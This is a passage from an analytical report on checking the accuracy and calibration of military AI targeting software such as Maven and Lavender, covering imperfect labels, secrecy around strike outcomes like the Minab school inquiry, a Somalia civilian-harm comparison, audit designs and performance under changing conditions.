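An imperfect reference standard is a source that checkers treat as ground truth although it makes errors of its own. Suppose software classifies buildings as military or civilian and is right 80 percent of the time. Analysts label the same buildings, and they are also right 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the software and the analysts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

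0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

If the software and the analysts each classify 80 percent of buildings correctly, the software's measured accuracy against the analysts' judgments depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68 percent of buildings, so the software appears to be 68 percent accurate. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it appears to be 100 percent accurate. If they never make the same mistake, it appears to be 60 percent accurate.

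The software and the analysts will tend to make the same mistakes when they use the same drone footage, phone records or informant. High agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right. This includes "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification, which is the Israeli military's stated goal. A better check is to have people who have not seen the software's score review evidence it never had, such as the results of a search of the building after troops capture the area.

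If a checker knows how accurate the labels are, and their errors are independent of the software's, the checker can correct for them. With labels that are 80 percent right for both kinds of building, the software's accuracy is (agreement − 0.2) / 0.6, so 68 percent agreement means the software is 80 percent accurate. An impossible result means an assumption is wrong. For example, 90 percent agreement would give an accuracy of 117 percent, so either the software and the labels tend to be wrong about the same buildings, or the labels are more accurate than the checker thought.

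Bad labels can also make calibrated scores look miscalibrated. If 90 percent of the buildings scored 0.9 really are military, labels that are right 80 percent of the time will mark 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of them as military. The software will then look overconfident, and lowering its scores from 0.9 to 0.74 would make them miscalibrated. Checking more buildings won't help, because the labels will be wrong at the same rate.

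Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, tested calibration against simulated annotators' answers on several datasets. On an income dataset, adjusting a program's scores to match the annotators' average answers raised its true calibration error from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. Correcting for the annotators' error rates before adjusting the scores lowered it to 0.8. The correction assumes that, among buildings of the same true type, an annotator's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on the program's score. An analyst who sees a score of 0.9 before deciding would probably violate that assumption.

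### Estimating error rates without an answer key

People who check targeting software rarely know how often their labels are wrong. Latent class methods try to estimate this from the pattern of agreement among several flawed sources. They assume that each building has a true type that nobody observes (the "latent", or hidden, class) and that each source misidentifies it at some rate. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard model in 1979.

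A simplified version, in which each source is equally likely to be wrong about military and civilian buildings, needs only a little algebra. Define a source's skill as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a coin toss has a skill of 0 and a perfect source has 1. For any two sources with independent errors,

2 × agreement − 1 = skill of one × skill of the other

Suppose no building has been inspected, but drone analysts and informants agree on 74 percent of buildings, drone analysts and intercepted calls on 66 percent, and informants and intercepted calls on 62 percent. The products of the skills in these pairs are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, respectively. The square of the drone analysts' skill is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so their skill is 0.8 and their accuracy is 90 percent. The same steps give an accuracy of 80 percent for the informants and 70 percent for the calls.

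The full model gives each source one error rate for military buildings and another for civilian ones. With three sources and an unknown share of military buildings, it has seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no sources can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of those patterns add up to 100 percent, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. A mirror-image solution, in which every source is usually wrong, fits equally well, so the analyst also has to assume that the sources are better than guessing.

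Two sources can be enough if there are two places to compare. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that about 3 percent of the first group and 72 percent of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. Those miss rates are close to the 3.0 and 3.3 percent found in an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture.

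An army could try this with two districts that have different shares of military buildings. But the method requires each source to have the same error rates in both places. Drone video probably has different error rates in open country and in a crowded city, where many more buildings look alike.

#### What a shared feed does to the estimate

All these calculations assume that the sources' errors are independent given the truth. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Intelligence sources often influence one another. An informant's tip may determine where a drone films, and the footage may then affect how a translator hears an ambiguous call.

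Suppose the software, a drone analyst and a network of residents are each right 80 percent of the time. The residents' errors are independent of the other two sources' errors, so the residents agree with each of them on 68 percent of buildings. The software and the analyst watch the same video and agree on 90 percent. A checker using the formula above would estimate that the software and the analyst are each about 95 percent accurate and the residents only 70 percent. If the software and the analyst agreed on everything, the estimates would be 100 and 68 percent. In both cases, the checker would underrate the residents, the only source that could have revealed the mistakes the other two share.

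With just three sources, an analyst can't detect shared errors from the data, because fitting the model uses all the available figures. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests, four of which could share errors. Assuming the tests were independent biased the results. Allowing for shared errors reduced precision only slightly, and they recommend doing so even when researchers are unsure that any exist. But they specified in their model which four tests might be related and that the fifth was separate. An army would need to know where each report came from to do the same.

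Errors can also coincide without a shared feed, because some cases are hard for everyone. Keddie and colleagues give the example of severe infections, which most tests detect more easily than mild ones. Similarly, a camera and a passer-by can both easily recognise a missile launcher in a field, but both might mistake a command post for a family home.

The casualty counts above are not fully independent either. Airwars uses official strike announcements in its grading, and Africa Command has reopened cases because of information Airwars sent it. Treating the two as independent sources in a latent class model would therefore be a mistake, even though they often disagree.

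### When the definition is in dispute

Sometimes the parties agree on every fact about a building or person and still disagree about the label, as they might over the police officers whom Lavender flagged. This differs from the cases discussed so far, in which each building or person had one true type that better evidence could reveal.

When sources define "fighter" differently, a latent class model's estimates of their accuracy depend on how many sources use each definition. Suppose 100 people include 60 members of an armed wing, 20 police officers and 20 others. Two intelligence agencies count the police as fighters and report 80 fighters. A human rights group doesn't, and reports 60. All three know each person's role, but the model fits their answers best if the agencies are perfect and the human rights group missed a quarter of the fighters. If two human rights groups and one agency had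 reported instead, the agency would appear to have wrongly labelled half of the civilians as fighters.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found the same effect in a different field. It applied the Dawid and Skene model to people's judgements of whether content was unsafe, and the model treated legitimate minority views as incompetence. This follows from the model's design, which assumes that every item has a single true answer.

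Outsiders can find it hard to separate disputes about facts from disputes about definitions. Local sources said that an American strike at Baghuz in Deir Ezzor in March 2019 killed at least 160 civilians, including up to 45 children. The coalition twice rejected the claim, and a later Army investigation concluded that nearly all the dead were combatants. The Army published only a summary, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the dispute is about who was there and how much is about who counts as a combatant.

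According to Airwars, the US has also struck small boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific since September 2025, calling their crews "narco-terrorists". Searching a boat could show whether it carried drugs, but whether carrying drugs makes someone a lawful target is a legal question.

A staff can at least separate the two kinds of question by recording facts instead of verdicts: whether the man belonged to the armed wing, whether he was a police officer, and whether he was carrying a weapon that day. It can then calculate the software's calibration under each definition. Suppose the software had assigned a score of 0.9 to each of the 80 people above, out of 100, who belonged to either the armed wing or the police. The share correct would be 100 percent under the agencies' definition and 75 percent under the human rights group's. The commander and the lawyers have to decide which definition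 applies, preferably before anyone sees which one makes the software look better.

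## Outcomes that are classified

Sometimes the army knows what was in a building and has the software's score for it on file. A clerk with access to both could compare them in an afternoon, even for ten thousand buildings. People without access can't make this comparison, usually because several different things are secret at once.

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Project Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the account of a survivor named Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released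 the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

Until then, no outsider could have counted the attack among Maven's results, and it is still hard to count. Maven's label was presumably "vehicle", which was correct. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was taking the people inside for fighters, and the published accounts don't show how anyone reached that conclusion.

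### What each secret hides

Armies do not normally publish the confidence score that the software gave a target before a strike. Without the scores, someone who learned the truth about every target could calculate how often the army was right, but not whether the software's confidence was justified. If 90 of 100 bombed buildings were military, the software might have scored them all 0.9, which would match the outcomes, or all 0.6, which would be too low.

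Outsiders can't calculate even the precision of the software's nominations when the military keeps secret which strikes they led to. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped identify targets in a series of air strikes. According to Airwars, the US military had never before publicly said this about individual strikes. The military later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian. But when The Independent looked into the death for *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been used. If that is accurate, the information is missing rather than secret, and someone with a security clearance couldn't find it either.

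Damage assessments would supply the labels for strikes in places that reporters cannot reach. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. By 3 December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year. Its earlier statements were sometimes wrong, as at El Buur, but outsiders could test them against local accounts.

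Secrecy can also discourage people from making a record at all. After the strike on the Minab school, staff finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), would normally then review all the available evidence, but nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One of CNN's sources said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a leaked assessment from the DIA, whose director later lost his job, contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme.

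When an inquiry is unpublished, outsiders cannot learn which step failed or how many other targets have the same fault. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war. If one entry in 200 were as out of date as Minab's, that would be 65 more mistaken targets. Officers planning strikes could have used this information too, but CNN's sources said Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers while the strikes continued. The sources also described new limits on planning details that the service branches used to share. People with clearances who can see the scores may therefore be unable to see the outcomes.

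### Who could check from inside

The Pentagon's operational test office evaluates major systems under realistic conditions. On a test range, its staff place the trucks themselves and know which are military, so they can check calibration before a system is used in war. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential work. The smaller office can still run good tests, but it has fewer people to build separate samples for different districts and types of target.

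The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records from across the department, and so is well placed to match scores with outcomes. The defense secretary may block an inquiry that touches operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be told. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen of his counterparts in other departments. The office still operates, but its next head has reason to be cautious about embarrassing the administration.

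The Pentagon also has an office that oversees its use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the office 70 percent understaffed, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

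Civilian-harm teams worked most directly on whether a target was real. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that these teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military sites, drew up no-strike lists and suggested smaller weapons. Hegseth cut their staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

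American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One person working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Staff had presumably prepared many of the targets earlier, but one person still could not have verified enough of them to measure an error rate.

Members of Congress with clearances can read secret findings, though they usually can't repeat them in public. Congress also controls the Pentagon's budget. Neither power had produced the Minab report by the autumn.

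### The demands for the Minab findings

In March 2026 Hegseth gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, which Reuters (2026) describes as a usual way to make investigators more independent. That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay after that came from having to examine mistakes going back years.

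Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June, a person familiar with the investigation told NBC News that it was complete and that the lawmakers who oversee the Pentagon had received no details. The Senate's draft defence bill that month would have restricted three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details of the strike, as Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) reports.

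On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week, along with a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. There was no sign of a release by early December.

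The Pentagon may have good reasons to withhold parts of it, since a full account could reveal how analysts collect intelligence or which other sites are in the database. The senators allowed for that by requesting an unclassified version, and the date of an election does not affect whether a detail would help Iran.

Even the full report would describe only one strike, so nobody could calculate an error rate from it, but it could establish what Maven showed the officers. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had expected the platform to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denied that this was its responsibility, but after the strike it added a function to look for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. An outsider can't judge whether that function would have caught the error at Minab without knowing what information the platform had.

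### Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders can try to get around the secrecy by comparing results before and after an army introduces software. Shabibi did this for American strikes in Somalia, in an analysis that The Intercept and Airwars published on 18 November 2026. Manson reported that Maven reached Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, and Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before its arrival with those for the two years after.

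Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) lists the study's main figures. The deaths per strike below follow from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

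Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also writes that other factors contributed to the rise in deaths, and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

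The higher rate may be partly due to chance. The rates correspond to about 9 of the earlier strikes (one in 7) and about 31 of the later ones (one in 5). The rate rose by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17, so the data are compatible with a small improvement, no change or a large deterioration.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The War Horse notes that the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for air strikes in 2016, so even the earlier period did not have a single set of rules.

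The study's figures fit three explanations equally well. The looser rules alone may have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 20 percent, with Maven making no difference. Without Maven, the rules might have raised the share to 27 percent, in which case Maven reduced it by about a quarter. Or the rules may have had no effect, in which case Maven made strikes over 40 percent more likely to be harmful.

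Outsiders don't know which strikes used Maven, so they have to measure its effect across all strikes, which also dilutes it. Suppose Maven contributed to a quarter of the later strikes and halved the risk to civilians in those. The share of all strikes that harmed civilians would fall only from 14 percent to 12.25 percent. Detecting a change that small with the usual 80 percent power would take about 5,800 strikes in each period. The study has 217 in total, so an outsider would probably find no evidence of a benefit even if there was one.

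The records may also have changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of Airwars' information on strikes before 2019, so the change in record-keeping falls inside the later period. If researchers searched more thoroughly in 2019, they would have found more harm without any change in the strikes.

A better comparison would use only strikes after the 2017 rule change, comparing the months before Maven's arrival with the months after it. The written rules would then be closer to constant, though there would be even fewer strikes to compare. The Pentagon could improve the study much more by marking which of the 153 later strikes used Maven. This would not reveal the locations of its drones or the names of its informants.

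One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster, so the software may have caused some of the additional strikes. Comparing deaths per strike leaves out that effect, while comparing total deaths includes it along with every strike that Trump's new rules would have produced anyway. The study weakens claims that Maven had demonstrably protected civilians in Somalia, but it does not show that Maven caused the deaths.

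### Comparing software with human targeting

Defenders of targeting software argue that critics should compare it with human performance rather than perfection. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* raises the possibility that the public will judge deaths from automation more harshly even if automated weapons prove safer overall. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's target selection process for the Minab strike, whether or not AI was involved.

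The argument is right to compare the software's error rate with the analysts' error rate. If analysts misidentify 20 percent of targets and the software misidentifies 10 percent, rejecting the software because of its mistakes would lead to more deaths, provided that the number of strikes stayed the same. But if the army used the software to make 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of misidentified targets would rise from 20 to 30 despite the lower error rate.

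But the defenders need a human error rate, and armies hide that too. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, drive around the city for about eight hours and mistaken him for an Islamic State bomber. Officials said the strike had stopped an imminent attack, and cited secondary explosions as evidence that the car had carried explosives. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike".

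The New York Times used security camera footage and interviews to reconstruct Ahmadi's day, and found that he had been loading containers of water. The military admitted its mistake 19 days after the strike. It then classified the full investigation and released only a summary of its conclusions.

Reporters could reach the house in Kabul, speak to Ahmadi's colleagues and obtain the footage. After a similar strike on a remote road, the army might still list the dead man as a bomber. The Kabul strike therefore adds one known mistake to the record of human targeting, but it doesn't show how many others went undiscovered. The house-to-house survey in northern Iraq suggests that roughly one target in ten was a mistake, but it covered only three places in one campaign.

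Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely performed as programmed. Even if they did, a system that performs as programmed could still be wrong about a third of its targets. To show that software is better than analysts, an army would need to have both judge the same target nominations and then verify their answers in the same way. It could do this in secret and publish only the two error rates.

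### Publishing results without the secrets

The US military already releases some information of this kind. Congress requires an annual report on civilian harm. In the report that became public in August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Just Security notes that Central Command has also released more than 200 investigations into civilian harm in response to freedom-of-information requests. It would help outsiders if the annual report also included whether software had nominated each target, but they would still depend on the military's decisions about which deaths to acknowledge.

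An army could also publish error rates by score band. It might report that it had randomly sampled 300 nominations scored around 0.9, verified them before any strike, and found 262 correct. That would reveal no locations or sources. But if it updated the figures after every strike, an enemy could see the number of errors go up by one and work out which strike had been a mistake.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, reduces that risk by adding random noise to published counts. With a common setting, the noise would typically change the published number of errors by about three. For 300 cases and a 10 percent error rate, that widens the margin of error from 3.4 to about 3.9 percentage points. Any published figure would be at most 1.65 times as likely if one case had turned out differently, so an enemy would learn little about a single strike.

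The noise does not hide a weakness that affects many cases. If an army reported that its software was wrong on 40 percent of command posts in cities, the enemy would know where to put its command posts. Those are also the figures that civilians in the cities would most want to see. Publishing only the overall error rate protects the army, but it can hide a high error rate in one district or for one class of target.

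Outsiders would have to trust the labels, too. An official figure would raise the same doubts as the 90 percent figure for Lavender unless it came with its definitions, its sampling method and an account of the evidence the checkers used.

Auditors with security clearances could examine the classified records and announce only whether the software passed. This would reveal less to an enemy, but a result without details can hide a weak test. Suppose auditors check 20 nominations scored 0.9 and fail the software if 15 or fewer are correct. If nominations with that score are actually correct 80 percent of the time, the software would still pass 63 percent of such tests. With 86 cases and the test described earlier, it would pass only about 20 percent of the time. Auditors should therefore publish the pass mark and the number of cases before they start.

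Auditors also need independence from the army that gives them access. If the army can choose the files or decline to invite them back after a bad result, a pass is much less reliable. Congress could appoint the auditors and guarantee their access by law, but the Minab inquiry shows how long a department can delay handing over a finished document.

The army could also seal the records now and open them later. It could publish a cryptographic hash of each day's scores, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Years later, it could release the scores and outcomes, and anyone could confirm that the scores had not changed. The hash would not show that the outcomes were correct or that the army had sealed every nomination. The delay is also a problem, because the army would probably have replaced the software by the time it opened the files.

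## Calibration when conditions change

When an army checks its software, it learns how the scores behaved on the cases it tested, but the next nominations may come from another country, season or camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of a system's training or testing and those of its use. It can ruin calibration even if the software doesn't change.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) describes an early military example. The US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program did well when its data came from one sensor, which viewed the ground at a slant and searched for a lone surface-to-surface missile. Staff then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was then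 right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 percent.

Simpson didn't say how many images the test used. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from his account which change made the software perform worse. The test is also five years old, and the 25 percent is no guide to what current software can do. The example is still useful because Simpson reported both the software's accuracy and its confidence. Later accounts of American recognition software report accuracy in several settings but not confidence.

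### Maven in desert, jungle and snow

The published accuracy figures for Maven are for its image recognition models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes these models from the platform that displays their output.

Many of the figures here come from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review by Kraus (2026), reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the early days in Somalia. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that scores also fell in Ukraine, to between 10 and 30 percent. The models couldn't recognise objects in snow, or tell a working tank from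 one with its turret blown off.

In Pentagon test data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says these analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, so they may have been better than average.

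These percentages probably don't all measure the same thing. The Somali figure relates to precision, because it is the share of detections that were wrong. The 60 percent figure could instead be the share of real objects that Maven found and named correctly, but none of these accounts defines it. Manson said that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline.

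Low accuracy also doesn't imply poor calibration. If Maven's confidence fell from 70 to 30 percent along with its success rate, officers in the Philippines could still have believed its scores, even though the tool performed poorly. If its confidence stayed at 70 percent, it was overconfident, which was the Air Force's problem. The published figures don't show which happened.

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the team in Ukraine brought the scores back up by collecting new satellite images and having the suppliers retrain the models, sometimes overnight. The team used pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, which were unusually easy to label because nobody doubted what they showed. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and an army can't get them as easily when it wants to retrain a program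 to find command posts in ordinary houses.

Similar problems have appeared in more recent work at sea. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and that a drop of spray can interfere with tracking on a boat that has only one camera.

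### Four kinds of change

Statisticians sort these problems by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, X is everything the software receives about a building, and Y is whether the building is actually military or civilian.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Targeting example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(X) | The chance that a building with given inputs is military, P(Y given X) | Snow covers the trucks, or a new sensor films them |
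| The base rate, P(Y) | How military and civilian buildings look, P(X given Y) | The army moves from a fortified front line to a quiet city |
| The meaning, P(Y given X) | The inputs | A barracks becomes a school behind the same walls |
| Whatever the enemy chooses | Possibly nothing | The enemy puts out decoys and hides the real launchers |

A change in inputs is usually called covariate shift, and a change in the base rate is usually called label shift (*Entropic Projection Alignment*, 2026). A change in meaning is often called concept drift.

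Changed inputs can harm calibration even when the rule connecting appearance to truth stays the same. The software learned an approximation of that rule from the pictures its developers had. A truck covered in snow is still a truck, but if none of those pictures contained snow, training did not correct the software's predictions for snowy scenes.

An enemy who knows what the software looks for can build decoys that make its scores too high. Suppose 10 objects in a district look like rocket launchers and 9 of them are real, so a score of 0.9 is right. If the enemy then builds 20 good wooden copies, only 9 of the 30 objects are real, or 30 percent, but the software still gives each one a score of 0.9. Camouflage causes the opposite mistake, because it makes the software miss real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches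 less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

In practice, moving to a new region usually involves several of these changes at once. Going from Afghanistan to the Philippines changed the background, the vehicles and presumably the share of people in view who were fighters. A correction designed for one kind of change can make calibration worse if another kind has also occurred.

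### The same score at a different base rate

A changed base rate is the easiest of the four to work out exactly. Suppose developers calibrated the software on 1,000 buildings near a front line, half of them in military use. The software gave a score of 0.9 to 225 of the 500 military buildings and 25 of the 500 civilian ones. So 225 of the 250 buildings with that score, or 90 percent, were military.

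The army then runs the same software on 1,000 buildings in a city where only 5 percent are in military use. Buildings of each type look the same as before, so the software still gives 0.9 to 45 percent of the military buildings and 5 percent of the civilian ones. On average, that is 22.5 of the 50 military buildings and 47.5 of the 950 civilian ones, so only 32 percent of the 70 nominations are right.

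Odds give the same answer without the head count. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The old base rate of 50 percent has odds of 1, and the new one of 5 percent has odds of 5/95, or 1/19. The new odds are 9 × 1/19 = 0.474, and the probability is 0.474 / 1.474 = 0.32.

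| Score where half the buildings are military | Correct probability where 5 percent are |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.994 | 0.90 |

An officer in the city who wants to be 90 percent sure therefore needs a score of 0.994. A program that rounds its scores to two decimal places shows both 0.99 and 0.994 as 0.99.

Balanced sets of examples are common in machine learning because a program learns little about military buildings from a set that hardly contains any. Searches in war, however, often cover ground with almost no targets. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten wrong detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, it would make 1,000 wrong detections over 100 square kilometres. If there were 50 tanks in that area and Maven found them all, fewer than 5 percent of its detections would be tanks.

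The base rate may also fall during a campaign, as the army destroys the targets it knows about. Suppose it has destroyed 400 of the 500 military buildings near the front, leaving 100 military buildings among the 600 that remain. The odds rule now lowers the probability that a building scored 0.9 is military to 0.64. Even 0.64 may be too high, because the rule assumes that the remaining targets look like the ones already destroyed. They have probably survived because they look more like ordinary houses.

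Staff can sometimes estimate the new base rate without visiting any building. They know from the front that the software gives 0.9 to 45 percent of military buildings and 5 percent of civilian ones. In the city it gives 0.9 to 7 percent of all buildings. If b is the unknown base rate, then

0.45b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.07

and b = 0.02 / 0.40 = 5 percent, which is correct. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops more efficient estimates for the same situation, with labelled data from one place and only unlabelled data from another.

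But suppose civilian buildings in this city have more loading bays than those near the front, and the software gives 7 percent of them a score of 0.9. Then even if the city had no military buildings, 7 percent of its buildings would still score 0.9. Staff using the equation would conclude that 50 buildings in 1,000 were military, and they could not detect the error from the 7 percent figure.

### Recalibration and its limits

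If staff have some verified cases from the new conditions, they can adjust the scores. The most common adjustment is temperature scaling, which raises the odds behind every score to the same power, 1/T, where T is the temperature. At a T of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because its odds fall from 9 to √9 = 3. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. Staff choose the T that makes the adjusted scores best fit the verified cases.

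Temperature scaling makes all the scores either more or less extreme, but it doesn't change their order. With two labels, it also can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, because it takes a root of the odds, and any root of a number above 1 is still above 1. So no temperature will turn the city's 0.9 into the 0.32 it should be. Making that correction requires the odds rule, or a more flexible adjustment fitted to verified cases from the city.

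The larger difficulty is that staff usually choose the temperature, T, before conditions change. The historical benchmark is a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that temperature scaling works in familiar conditions but often fails under even a moderate shift.

Newer image models still have this problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that adjusting confidence scores after training improved current models' calibration considerably in normal conditions and under mild image corruption. The benefit shrank sharply as the shift grew, and under severe shifts the adjusted scores could be worse calibrated than the original ones. This could easily happen with a program that was underconfident in testing, because the adjustment would raise its confidence just before it was used on images it couldn't interpret.

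#### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues' own experiment is closer to targeting, although their models classified scenes, such as types of land use, and did not look for weapons. They took 16 image models, some trained on satellite or aerial pictures and some on ordinary photographs, and fitted a simple classifier on top of each. They added simulated cloud and other disturbances to the test images at increasing levels of severity.

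On two of the datasets, models trained on satellite and aerial pictures had an average calibration error of about 2 percentage points in clear conditions, about the same as models trained on ordinary photographs. At the third grade of cloud, their error was 44 points, compared with 25 for the models trained on ordinary photographs. The ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer would have learned little from the clear-image results about which model to use in bad weather.

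A safeguard that lets software decide only when its confidence is high, and sends every other case to a person, catches only the mistakes made with low confidence. At the heaviest grade of cloud, the models' accuracy averaged 15 percent, but their confidence was still high enough to keep nearly every case from going to a person. The safeguard would not have helped with the Air Force's missile recogniser, which made its mistakes with high confidence.

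Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could make up for the damage. An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained programs. If five programs give a snow-covered vehicle 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.25, the average is 0.6, and the spread in their scores is a useful warning. The method helps much less when all five were trained on the same desert footage and make the same mistake.

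A third method, a statistical model called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. In a hypothetical case with errors of 40 points in cloud and 2 in clear weather, the method would change them to 20 and 6, lowering the average error only if more than one image in six were cloudy. An army can see when it is cloudy, so it could use the Gaussian process on those images and the ordinary scores on the rest, but this would not work for changes that nobody can see.

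Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on changes that occur in practice, such as new hospital scanners or photographs from other places. Ensembles improved calibration in both familiar and changed conditions. So did starting from a foundation model (a large model already trained on a broad collection of images) instead of training from scratch. For single models, the best strategy was to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as textures, to those used for recalibration.

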